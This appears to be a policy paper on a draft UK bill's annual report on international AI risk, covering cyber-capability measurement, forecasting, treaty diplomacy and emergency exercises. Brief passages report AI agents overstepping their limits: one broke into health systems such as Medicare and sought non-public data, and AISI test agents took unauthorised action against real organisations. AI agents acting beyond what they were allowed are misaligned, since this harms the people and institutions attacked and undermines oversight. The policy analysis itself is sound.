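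ITPro reports that British ministers plan to require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours. This would help when the victim knows about the attack, but Services Australia did not know it had been attacked, so the company whose agent did the damage would also need a duty to report. After the Hugging Face attack, a committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether ministers thought them adequate.

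An annual report can allow for late discoveries even without new powers. For each incident, the minister should give the date it happened, the dates the company and the government learned of it, and who found it. Each report should also correct the previous year's count and any errors in early accounts of the incidents. In September, for example, Marles described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare as entirely normal, with access only to public information, but the later timeline includes a failed attempt to get non-public data there.

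### States, criminals and accidents

To assess the risk from states and criminals, it is useful to know how long only a few companies' models have the most dangerous skills. AISI found in mid-2026 that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A count of actual attacks would be a more direct measure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Press accounts give no totals and no rule for deciding when an attack is "AI-assisted", so some of the rise could come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The annual report should publish the number of attacks and the rule used to classify them.

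Intentions are harder to measure, and most of the evidence about foreign states is secret. A minister can still publish a judgement without revealing the sources, as American intelligence agencies do about China.

The Bill's phrase "state and non-state actors" poorly describes some of the year's worst incidents, which were accidents. Nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Medicare. AISI had a similar accident during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Ministers should count such cases separately from crimes and hostile acts, because punishment can deter criminals and foreign states, but preventing accidents depends on better containment and supervision.

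### How likely, how bad and how sure

The assessment has to state separately how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, because a frequent minor harm and an unlikely catastrophe call for different responses. It also has to state how good the evidence is.

British intelligence analysts express likelihood with a standard set of terms, the probability yardstick:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
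| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the bands discourage analysts from arguing over differences too small for anyone to judge. A reader who hasn't seen the table might take "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of one in twenty, so a public report should print the percentage beside the term every time.

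Official statements about AI rarely meet this standard. According to The Straits Times, the NCSC has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. That is sensible advice whether the chance is 10% or 90%, so an MP learns very little about the risk from it. AISI's letter to the Prime Minister similarly warned that AI "could" outpace human control, and a reader cannot tell whether the directors meant a one-in-ten chance or better than even.

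The directors also called themselves "highly uncertain". This describes their confidence, which is separate from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who suspects an untested coin is bent may also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. Analysts usually rate their confidence as high, moderate or low according to the quality of the evidence and how much the judgement depends on assumptions. When confidence is low, the minister should say what is missing, which for AI will often be access to a model or to a company's records.

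### Comparisons and forecasts

Each finding should show what has changed since the last report. If the test method has also changed, the two reports' figures may be hard to compare. AISI has shown that letting models use more computing power during a test changes their measured skill and how fast the frontier appears to move. If officials raise the limit on computing power between reports, part of the apparent progress will come from the higher limit. They should rerun the older models under the new method where they can, and otherwise say that the figures aren't comparable.

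Forecasts should be worded so that people can check them later. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter warned that using AI to build AI could significantly speed up progress as early as 2027. At the end of 2027, two honest people could disagree about whether this had happened. A checkable version would name a measure, a threshold, a deadline, a probability and a source for judging the outcome.

Officials could then assess their forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy in which lower is better. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A Home Office forecast of 70% would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened and 0.7² = 0.49 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

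One result shows almost nothing about how accurate the forecasts are, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But a report with three forecasts under each of the six subjects would produce eighteen results a year. After four or five years, Parliament could see whether the events ministers called "likely" had happened 55–75% of the time. Civil servants may resist having their mistakes reported, and they might choose easy questions to protect their score. Outside experts could suggest some of the questions to reduce this risk.

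### The National Risk Register

The British government already produces a classified and a public assessment of the emergencies the country might face. Officials use the classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, to decide what the country should prepare for. The public version, the National Risk Register, comes from the same process and covers many of the same dangers, from floods to terrorist attacks, but omits or condenses the most sensitive material. The Home Office could write the annual international report in the same way, by first completing a full secret assessment and then removing detail for publication while keeping the judgements intact.

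For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst version of the event that is plausible enough to justify planning. It isn't a prediction. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact on five-point scales. In the 2023 edition of the register, the likelihood bands ran from below 0.2% to above 25%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts.

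This works well for river floods, because decades of measurements show how often the water reaches a given height. For terrorism and other malicious acts, officials judge attackers' intentions and capabilities and how vulnerable the targets are, but they still have past attacks to learn from. Nobody has ever seen an ASI system, so officials have no past events from which to estimate how likely a disaster is. The word "reasonable" is also hard to apply, because officials can only discard the least likely versions of an event if they have some idea which ones those are, and experts disagree sharply about this.

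AI is also improving so quickly that a likelihood score could be right at the start of the register's two-year period for malicious acts and badly wrong by the end. Over two years, the length of cyberattack tasks that AI can complete would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

The method is still useful because a worst-case scenario gives planners something definite to prepare for, even when its probability is little more than a guess. AI also changes the likelihood of dangers already in the register, such as attacks on the power grid, and officials can score those changes in the usual way. The 2023 edition treated AI itself mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time, and did not give it a worst-case scenario. For systems unlike any that exist, the annual report would do better to track the indicators and specify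 in advance which levels would cause concern.

The register's scale would also work better than the yardstick for rare disasters. The yardstick's "remote chance" covers everything up to 5%, so a one-in-twenty catastrophe gets the same label as a one-in-a-million one. The register separates the small probabilities but puts everything above 25% in a single band. An AI risk assessment needs fine distinctions at both ends, which is another reason to give probabilities as numbers.

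### A sample entry on cyber capability

AISI's cyber figures are detailed enough to show what a complete finding might look like. Its main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It tests models to find the task length at which each succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

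To measure progress, AISI estimates how long the time horizon takes to double by fitting a curve to the results of the best model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated eight months, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply it by about 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had time horizons well above both trends.

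The drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months probably overstates how suddenly progress sped up. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when "reasoning" models that work through problems step by step appeared. The earlier estimate covered a longer period of slower progress, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) described it as an upper bound. AISI also had data on few models, although leaving out any one of them moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

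Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested with ten security professionals, found doubling times for offensive cyber skills of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't fully confirm the rates, because all three groups use METR's method and would share any flaw in it.

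AISI's tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but the results understate what they can do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

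The entry below uses AISI's evidence up to May 2026. The probabilities, confidence ratings and forecast are illustrations, not AISI's judgements.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best AI systems can carry out much longer cyberattack tasks without human help than a year ago. It is almost certain (95% or more) that the length of task they complete reliably has at least doubled. |
| Impact | Attackers will need less skill and time to break into weakly defended networks. We cannot yet estimate the effect on well-defended ones. |
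| Evidence | AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models exceeded both trends. One of them completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, in six and three of ten attempts. |
| Confidence | High that capability is rising quickly. Moderate in the rate up to February. Low in the current rate, because the newest models are at the limit of the tests. |
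| Change since last year | Faster growth. Part of the difference between the two estimates may reflect the periods they cover. |
| What would raise our concern | A model completes a simulated attack against a network with active defences, or repeats its success on a larger set of tasks lasting more than eight hours. |
| What would lower it | Success falls sharply on longer tasks, cheating turns out to explain many of the high scores, or the next leading models fall below the 4.7-month trend. |
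| Forecast | There is a 70% chance that, within twelve months, a model will complete an AISI simulation with active defences at least once in ten attempts. AISI's published results will settle this. |
| Withheld | The restricted annex contains task details and unpublished results for named models. |

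## What should the report say about diplomacy?

Clause 35 includes two summaries of diplomacy, one of meetings and one of steps towards a treaty. They are only as demanding as the duties they refer to.

Clause 33 of ControlAI's draft requires a ministerial meeting in each half of the calendar year, so meetings on 30 June and 1 July would satisfy it. The Home Secretary can choose which governments outside the Five Eyes to approach, so the clause does not require contact with China.

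Under clause 32, the Home Secretary only has to "seek to secure" the worldwide ban, because no law can make a negotiation succeed. Besides providing for the ban and inspections, the treaty should let other countries join later and let members take measures to induce them to join.

One of the Bill's stated purposes is "demonstrable progress" towards this treaty, but clause 35 only requires the report to describe steps towards it. The summary of meetings also covers only steps taken by the Home Secretary. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has led Britain's AI diplomacy himself, so a department that reads the clause literally could leave out his most important conversations.

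### Meetings and results

A list of meetings gives a legislature little information, as the first official talks on AI between the United States and China show. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the outcomes "modest".

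Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration. A yearly list of meetings would have shown one entry for Geneva and nothing after it, while a record of results would have shown the commitment in 2024 and the loss of the channel in 2025.

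Talks without commitments can still be useful, because officials learn whom to call and what the other side fears. The list of meetings should therefore stay, but as an appendix. The main text should be a register of commitments, with these details for each:

- the exact words, and where each government published them
- who made the commitment, and whether it is legally binding
- the deadline, if there is one
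- whether the government concerned has kept it, missed the deadline or dropped it, and how British officials know

Each entry should stay in the register until the government concerned has met or abandoned the commitment. Otherwise, a failed promise would disappear from the next report.

The register should also list refusals, including Britain's own. In February 2025 the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A British report for that year should have explained both decisions. Naming a government that has refused a private request may damage relations with it, so the minister might publish the subject of the request and put the government's name in the restricted annex.

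### How much to reveal about negotiating aims

The first annual international report must include the government's negotiating objectives. Legislators need them to judge whether talks are succeeding, but foreign negotiators will read them too.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. If a government has publicly staked its reputation on a demand, the other side may have to meet it or go without a deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam extended the argument in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A government negotiates both with foreigners and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would approve the "win-set". A small win-set improves the negotiator's bargaining position but makes the talks more likely to fail.

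Suppose Britain and another country are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centres. Britain wants 12 inspections but would accept as few as 4. The other country wants none but would accept as many as 10. Both would accept any number from 4 to 10.

Britain gives away very little by publishing its aim of 12 visits, but if it publishes its minimum of 4, the other country will offer only 4. If Parliament forbids ministers to ratify a treaty with fewer than 8 visits, the range of possible agreements shrinks to between 8 and 10, and Britain gets a better deal. But if the other country's limit had been 7, the same law would have prevented an agreement that both governments wanted.

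A public commitment works only if the other side believes that the government making it has a lot to lose by breaking it. In March 2020, at the start of trade talks with the United States, the British government published its objectives and said that the price the NHS pays for drugs was not "on the table". The talks produced no trade agreement. In December 2025 a different government, which had much less to lose by abandoning an earlier government's commitment, agreed to pay more for new medicines in return for relief from American tariffs.

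### American and British practice

American trade law makes negotiating aims public but keeps bargaining positions confidential. The Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015 set out the country's general objectives. The US Trade Representative, the President's trade negotiator, had to publish a detailed summary of specific objectives at least 30 days before talks began. Members of Congress and cleared advisers could read the negotiating texts in confidence. The agreement had to be made public 60 days before the President signed it. The fast-track procedure that went with these rules lapsed in July 2021.

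The Trump administration followed this approach when it renegotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement. It published its objectives in July 2017 and signed a new agreement with Canada and Mexico in November 2018, which Congress later approved by large majorities. Publication evidently did not prevent a deal, though one success can't show whether secrecy would have produced better terms. The objectives were safe to publish partly because they were vague. The administration promised to reduce the trade deficit but gave no figure, so Canada and Mexico could not learn the least that Washington would accept, and Congress had no target by which to judge the result.

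If Britain demands a particular kind of inspection in talks on an AI treaty, it may reveal what its intelligence agencies cannot detect without such inspections. This danger seldom arises in trade talks.

Parliament usually sees a treaty only after ministers have signed it. Before ratifying a treaty, the government must normally lay it before both Houses for 21 sitting days under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Commons can block ratification by voting against it, but MPs cannot amend the text and the government need not arrange a vote. Ministers have no general duty to publish their negotiating objectives before talks begin, although they did so for the trade talks with the United States.

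The 2010 Act does not apply to political declarations, which are not binding in international law. If the Manchester Compact takes that form, Parliament will have no statutory right to examine it before or after leaders agree it. An annual report would then matter more than it would for a treaty.

The first report should publish each objective, the reason for it and a test of success. It should include a red line only if ministers want to limit their own freedom to compromise. The restricted annex should hold the minimum terms, the order in which Britain would make concessions, and officials' estimates of what other governments would accept. Clause 35 requires objectives only in the first report, so later reports should also state whether the objectives have changed. Otherwise, ministers could lower them after a bad year and then report success.

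### Choosing a forum

The first report must also assess the international forums where Britain could pursue a treaty. It should say whether each forum includes the countries most able to build dangerous systems, can bind its members, and can check what they do.

The G20 includes the United States, China and large developing economies such as India and Brazil, but it cannot compel any of them. The Five Eyes governments already share secrets, which would help with verification, but China is not a member. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much broader, though the scientific panel that reports to it may not examine military AI. Direct talks between the United States and China bring together the two most important governments but exclude Britain.

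Britain could also assemble a smaller group of countries that already agree. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that ministers want to use the G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Such a group could move quickly, but without the United States it would have no direct authority over most of the leading developers. Talking about the coalition in public may weaken Britain's position in the G20, because reluctant governments would learn that Britain may settle for an agreement without them.

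### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By the end of November the proposal was called the Manchester Compact, and Burnham was aiming for G20 members to sign it at their 2027 summit (Associated Press, 2026). The leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*).

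10 Downing Street has published four "guardrails" for the agreement. As written, they are closer to principles than commitments. The right-hand column lists suggested results that Parliament could check.

| Guardrail | Possible measure of success |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Governments agree on a test of whether developers can detect and stop a misbehaving system, and publish which developers pass |
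| Governments and the public know the risks, and developers report incidents quickly | The number of G20 countries that require incident reports by law, and their deadlines |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The number of countries whose testers have a legal right of access to models |
| AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Too broad to measure as a whole; specific controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could be counted |

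The first guardrail depends on science that may not be ready, as AISI's directors warned in their November letter. The second and third are easier to put into law, but Britain has not yet done so, and other governments will notice if it asks them to go first.

Burnham also has little time. He acknowledged that the world needed to move faster than November 2027, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

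### American opposition

The United States has opposed international controls for most of the time Burnham has been promoting them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before a G20 ministerial meeting in September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. Stan points out that the G20's agreed wording can influence what national governments do, even though it isn't binding.

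That meeting produced the "Carolina Principles", which President Trump summarised as "SMART Rules and Standards, NOT more Regulation". Townhall's *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (2026), a partisan commentary celebrating the outcome, quotes his claim that everyone agreed to them. The first report should say whether Britain did, and how the Compact fits with what British ministers accepted.

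Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has also declared that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the technology needed watching.

The word "standards" may give Britain an opening. Its first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. AISI is due to publish proposals before the Miami summit in December. Countries can adopt a common test without creating an international body, so Washington could accept such a test without reversing its position. It would probably be much less willing to accept a duty to admit independent inspectors.

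The sample entry below uses public evidence up to 4 December 2026. The form of the agreement, the numerical targets and the position on the Carolina Principles are invented.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Aim | G20 leaders agree the Manchester Compact on 27–28 November 2027. |
| Form | A political declaration. We are not seeking a binding treaty at this stage, so the Compact will not meet the aim in clause 32. |
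| Targets | Twelve G20 members promise to require incident reports by law. Eight promise independent testers access to the most capable models. |
| Commitments so far | We have no public commitments from other governments to report. |
| Opposition | The United States opposes new international bodies to govern AI. We believe common technical standards are consistent with the Carolina Principles. |
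| Next test | Whether the Miami summit's final statement supports work on AISI's proposed standards. |
| Withheld | Our minimum terms, and our estimates of what other governments would accept. |

A minister who dislikes the Bill might resist the second row. Clause 32 requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, while Burnham wants guardrails. If the Bill became law, an honest report would have to state whether the Compact was a first step towards the ban or a substitute for it.

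### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about "SI incidents". The next day China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The statements also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which was to happen "by" November according to the White House and "in" November according to the State Council.

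The two names probably have the same scope, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a British minister who copied the American phrase would mislead Parliament. The Bill reserves "superintelligence" for systems that can defeat or displace a country's authorities, while the American phrase could cover an ordinary chatbot. The minister should give both names and explain them.

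Neither government's announcement defined "incident". The channel might cover only an AI system that attacks a nuclear power station, or it might also cover an agent that breaks into a health statistics portal.

The channel was still unfinished on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to share best practice on testing advanced models before release. It was unclear in early December whether the November exchange had taken place. Trump and Xi did meet in China that month, and Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. A register of commitments should therefore list it as an oral understanding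 reported by one side, which is weaker evidence than the Lima statement of 2024.

Even with a working channel, governments need information to send a warning, and Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies do not currently supply it. No US federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has broad power over its technology companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies. Either government could therefore fail to send a warning because it did not know about an incident.

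Britain has no part in the channel, so a minister could leave it out of the diplomatic summaries without breaching clause 35. Parliament would still want to know whether Britain would hear about a warning that passed between Washington and Beijing. A first report could cover the subject in one paragraph:

> The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Washington calls "super intelligence" incidents. Neither country's announcement defined an incident. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary said the two countries were still establishing the channel. We cannot confirm that either has used it. Britain is not a party to the agreement. We have asked the United States to pass on any warning that affects this country, and it has [agreed / refused / not yet replied].

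## What should the report say about contingency plans?

If Washington passed on a warning about a dangerous AI system, British ministers might have only hours to decide how to respond. Clause 34 of ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to work out most of that response in advance, in documents called preparedness plans. Under clause 35, the annual international report to Parliament must summarise any revisions to those plans and give the reasons for them. It need not include how the plans performed when officials tested them.

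### What clause 34 requires

The plans must cover three events: a precursor skill nearing a dangerous level, the likely development of an ASI system, and the existence of one. The Home Secretary decides when a skill poses a material risk to UK security, but the clause sets no threshold, so officials would have to write one into the plans. Otherwise ministers might delay their response while they argue about whether an emergency has begun.

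For these events, the plans must describe how the government would use the Bill's enforcement powers, including notices that order a developer to stop work or preserve evidence. They must also cover how the armed forces, the intelligence services, the police and other public authorities would work together, how Britain would share information with the Five Eyes and other governments, and what ministers would tell the public. The plans must provide for keeping the government and critical infrastructure running if an ASI system appears.

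The list leaves out AI companies, which is a serious omission because the people best placed to shut down a misbehaving system usually work for the company that runs it. If that company did all its work abroad, it would commit no offence under the Bill, so the enforcement powers would be little help and the plans would depend on another government.

The Home Secretary would have six months from Royal Assent to write the plans, and would then have to test all or part of them at least once every six months. Under the draft, the testing periods run from the date the first plans are "published". But the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the plans, only to lay a summary before Parliament, and it sets no deadline for the summary, so a reluctant minister could claim that the first testing period had not begun. Parliament could prevent this by counting from the day the Home Secretary approves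 the plans.

The summary may leave out anything that would harm national security, international relations or the effectiveness of the plans. The last of these is not a ground for withholding material under clause 35. The ISC would receive the full plans, on confidentiality terms set by the Home Secretary.

### Revisions and reasons

A contingency plan reflects what officials expected when they wrote it, so an honest reason for revising it shows MPs what officials have learned since. Suppose the old plan gave one official the authority to order a data centre to shut down, and the new plan gives it to three. MPs learn little from the change alone. If the report explains that nobody could reach the official for five hours during an exercise, MPs learn that the old plan could have failed because one person was unreachable, and they can ask whether other plans have the same weakness.

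The Home Secretary must review the plans at least once in each reporting period, and after any event that materially affects "the assumptions on which the plans are based". Officials can apply this test only if they have written the assumptions down. A numbered list in the plans would let the minister state in the annual report which assumption failed, even when the details of the new arrangements have to be withheld.

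Under Clause 35, if an exercise goes badly and the Home Secretary changes nothing, there is no revision to report, so Parliament may never hear about the failure. The Home Secretary should therefore report every exercise, the number of lessons it produced and how many of them officials have acted on. In a year without revisions, the report should explain why no assumption needed changing.

### Exercise Cygnus

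Exercise Cygnus, the government's last big influenza exercise before Covid-19, shows why those numbers matter. In October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary pandemic, starting in its seventh week. In the scenario, the virus affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024).

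The official report on the exercise listed 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals and social care could not expand fast enough, and organisations had made their plans separately. Some participants had relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu outbreak instead of consulting the plans.

A committee of ministers met in February 2017 and ordered more work, but did not mention the report's main conclusion in its discussion. The committee never met again. The board set up to do the work missed its early 2018 deadline and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during a real pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

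Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the board's existence reassuring. An annual report that mentioned only the board might have reassured MPs too, but reporting the 14 unfinished lessons would have made that much less likely.

### How the Cygnus report came out

Officials gave the full report to everyone who took part and a shorter version to local emergency planners, but did not publish the report. When Covid-19 arrived, MPs, journalists and doctors asked to see it. On 13 May 2020 the health minister Jo Churchill replied that her department "does not routinely publish reports on exercises", as Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020) records. By then the Sun had described a leaked copy, and the Guardian had put the report on its website.

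The next day, Kevin Dodds, an official in the health department, advised ministers to publish. His paper, *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus* (Dodds, 2023), which the Inquiry later released, explained why the department had refused until then:

- Ministers and officials needed privacy while they were still working on the lessons.
- Accounts of extreme measures for influenza might confuse and alarm people during a different pandemic.
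- Publication could create pressure to release reports on other exercises, including some with national security implications, and people might speak less freely in future ones.

Government lawyers had put the chance of losing a freedom of information case at 50 to 70 per cent. Dodds also assured ministers that there were "no major gaps" in acting on the lessons, and listed planning for extra hospital and social care capacity as complete. The Inquiry found that this planning was incomplete when the pandemic began. Its figure of 14 unfinished lessons comes from the *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*, dated 26 June, six weeks after the advice.

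Ministers did not publish the Cygnus report until 20 October 2020, four years after the exercise and more than five months after the Guardian did. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the government had been cautious because publication might have harmed the response to Covid-19. Moosa Qureshi, one of the campaigners who had gone to court for the report, complained in Mondaq's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus report* that ministers had released what newspapers had printed months earlier, without the healthcare data he expected.

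### Did secrecy cause the failure?

Secrecy cannot explain why the people who had the report did so little with it. The Inquiry called a lack of openness only "a possible cause" of inaction, and gave more space to shortages of staff and money, bureaucracy, and the loss of knowledge as officials and ministers changed jobs. Nobody can know whether publication would have embarrassed ministers into finishing the work.

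There is better evidence that secrecy kept useful information from people outside government who could have acted on it. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another body's court case. It first heard in 2022 about Alice, another 2016 exercise, which covered the coronavirus disease MERS. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' planning.

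The case is also a poor guide to the harm that publication can do. The leak put the report online in the middle of a pandemic, when officials thought publication would be dangerous, but nobody could separate its effect from everything else that happened that spring. And unlike a hostile state or a criminal, a virus cannot change its behaviour in response to a published plan. Cygnus therefore supports publishing what an exercise found and how much work remains, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government could safely publish the details of its plan for an attack.

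### The Inquiry's recommendation

The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. An action plan setting out who will do what should follow within six months of the exercise. The Inquiry also recommended reports to each legislature at least every three years, listing the recommendations that ministers had accepted or rejected, the timetable for acting on them and progress since the last report.

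For AI, ministers should apply the national security exception to particular details. If they applied it to whole exercises, they could withhold almost everything, since nearly any serious AI emergency would affect national security.

Reporting on exercises has improved since Cygnus, but it is still slow. Exercise Pegasus, which tested the response to an invented virus, took place over three main days in September and October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* records a minister telling the Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in summer 2026 and a report that winter. Early findings went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. In *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), the Scottish Government also promises to publish findings from the largest exercises.

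The government may argue that the Inquiry's three months begin only when the recovery phase ends. That timetable would not work for AI exercises, because if officials took more than a year to report on one, two more would have taken place before the public read about the first.

Cygnus also had a narrow scenario. It began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, so participants never practised stopping the virus from spreading at the start. The annual international report should describe each exercise's scenario in a sentence or two, so that outside experts can point out what officials forgot to test.

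### What to publish and what to withhold

Much of the information that lets Parliament judge a plan is of little use to an attacker:

| Usually safe to publish | Usually better withheld |
|---|---|
| That a plan exists, and when ministers last reviewed it | The trigger levels for emergency action |
| Which minister and department lead the response | The names and contact details of officials on call |
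| When an exercise took place, who took part and the general scenario | Fallback sites and backup communications |
| How many lessons it produced, how many are complete and the deadline for the rest | Response times, and weaknesses that officials have not yet fixed |
| The legal powers that the plan relies on | The order in which officials would disconnect systems |

The risk assessment should state publicly which test results would raise concern and lead ministers to look at the evidence again. Triggers for emergency action are more sensitive, because a developer who knew that the government would intervene at a certain score might hold a model just below it or arrange the test to get a lower result. Thresholds for reporting incidents have to be public, or companies won't know when to report.

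The minister can often publish a weakness after fixing it. If the report said "We had no cover at weekends" while that was still true, an attacker would know when to strike. Once officials have arranged cover, MPs can see from the same sentence that the exercise was useful.

### Emergency powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a framework for AI emergencies in September 2025, modelled on Britain's approach to biological threats. A summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, describes its four objectives:

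- **Anticipation:** the government gets access to information about threats from the most advanced AI.
- **Prevention:** government and companies take proportionate steps against known threats.
- **Preparation:** they regularly test the whole of society's readiness, and leading AI companies take part.
- **Response:** the government has strong legal powers to make companies act quickly in a crisis.

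Clause 34 deals mainly with the last two objectives, but it does not bring companies into the exercises. The Centre's proposal is better on this point, because an exercise in which civil servants play the developer cannot test whether the real company would respond when contacted.

The Centre also found that the government lacked the powers it would need. It proposed powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis, and wanted companies to report serious incidents. TIME gave terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples of such emergencies. In 2026 Sobel, who later introduced the Bill, proposed an amendment to separate cyber security legislation. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk", and eleven MPs backed it, according to TechRound.

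ControlAI's draft would provide much of this through an "emergency direction". The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity, or restrict the use of a system, for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law. A government without such a power can still plan to shut down a system, but it would be relying on the company to agree. The annual report should therefore state whether the government has the legal power to take each main action in the plan. Publishing this reveals very little, because anyone can read the law.

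Chinese President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control, an accident with no attacker to deter or arrest, as a class of emergency that needs its own preparation.

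### The American catastrophe law

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 connects risks, plans and exercises more closely than clause 35 does. Congress passed it as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, must report to Congress every ten years on disasters that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. The government must also add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to its emergency plans and test the strategy in an exercise. Congress then receives an after-action report on how the exercise went, which clause 35 does not provide for.

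The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND warned that AI could make some of the other dangers worse. A ten-year interval between assessments is much too long for AI, though it is reasonable for asteroids, whose paths astronomers can calculate far ahead.

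### A sample entry on the Hugging Face attack

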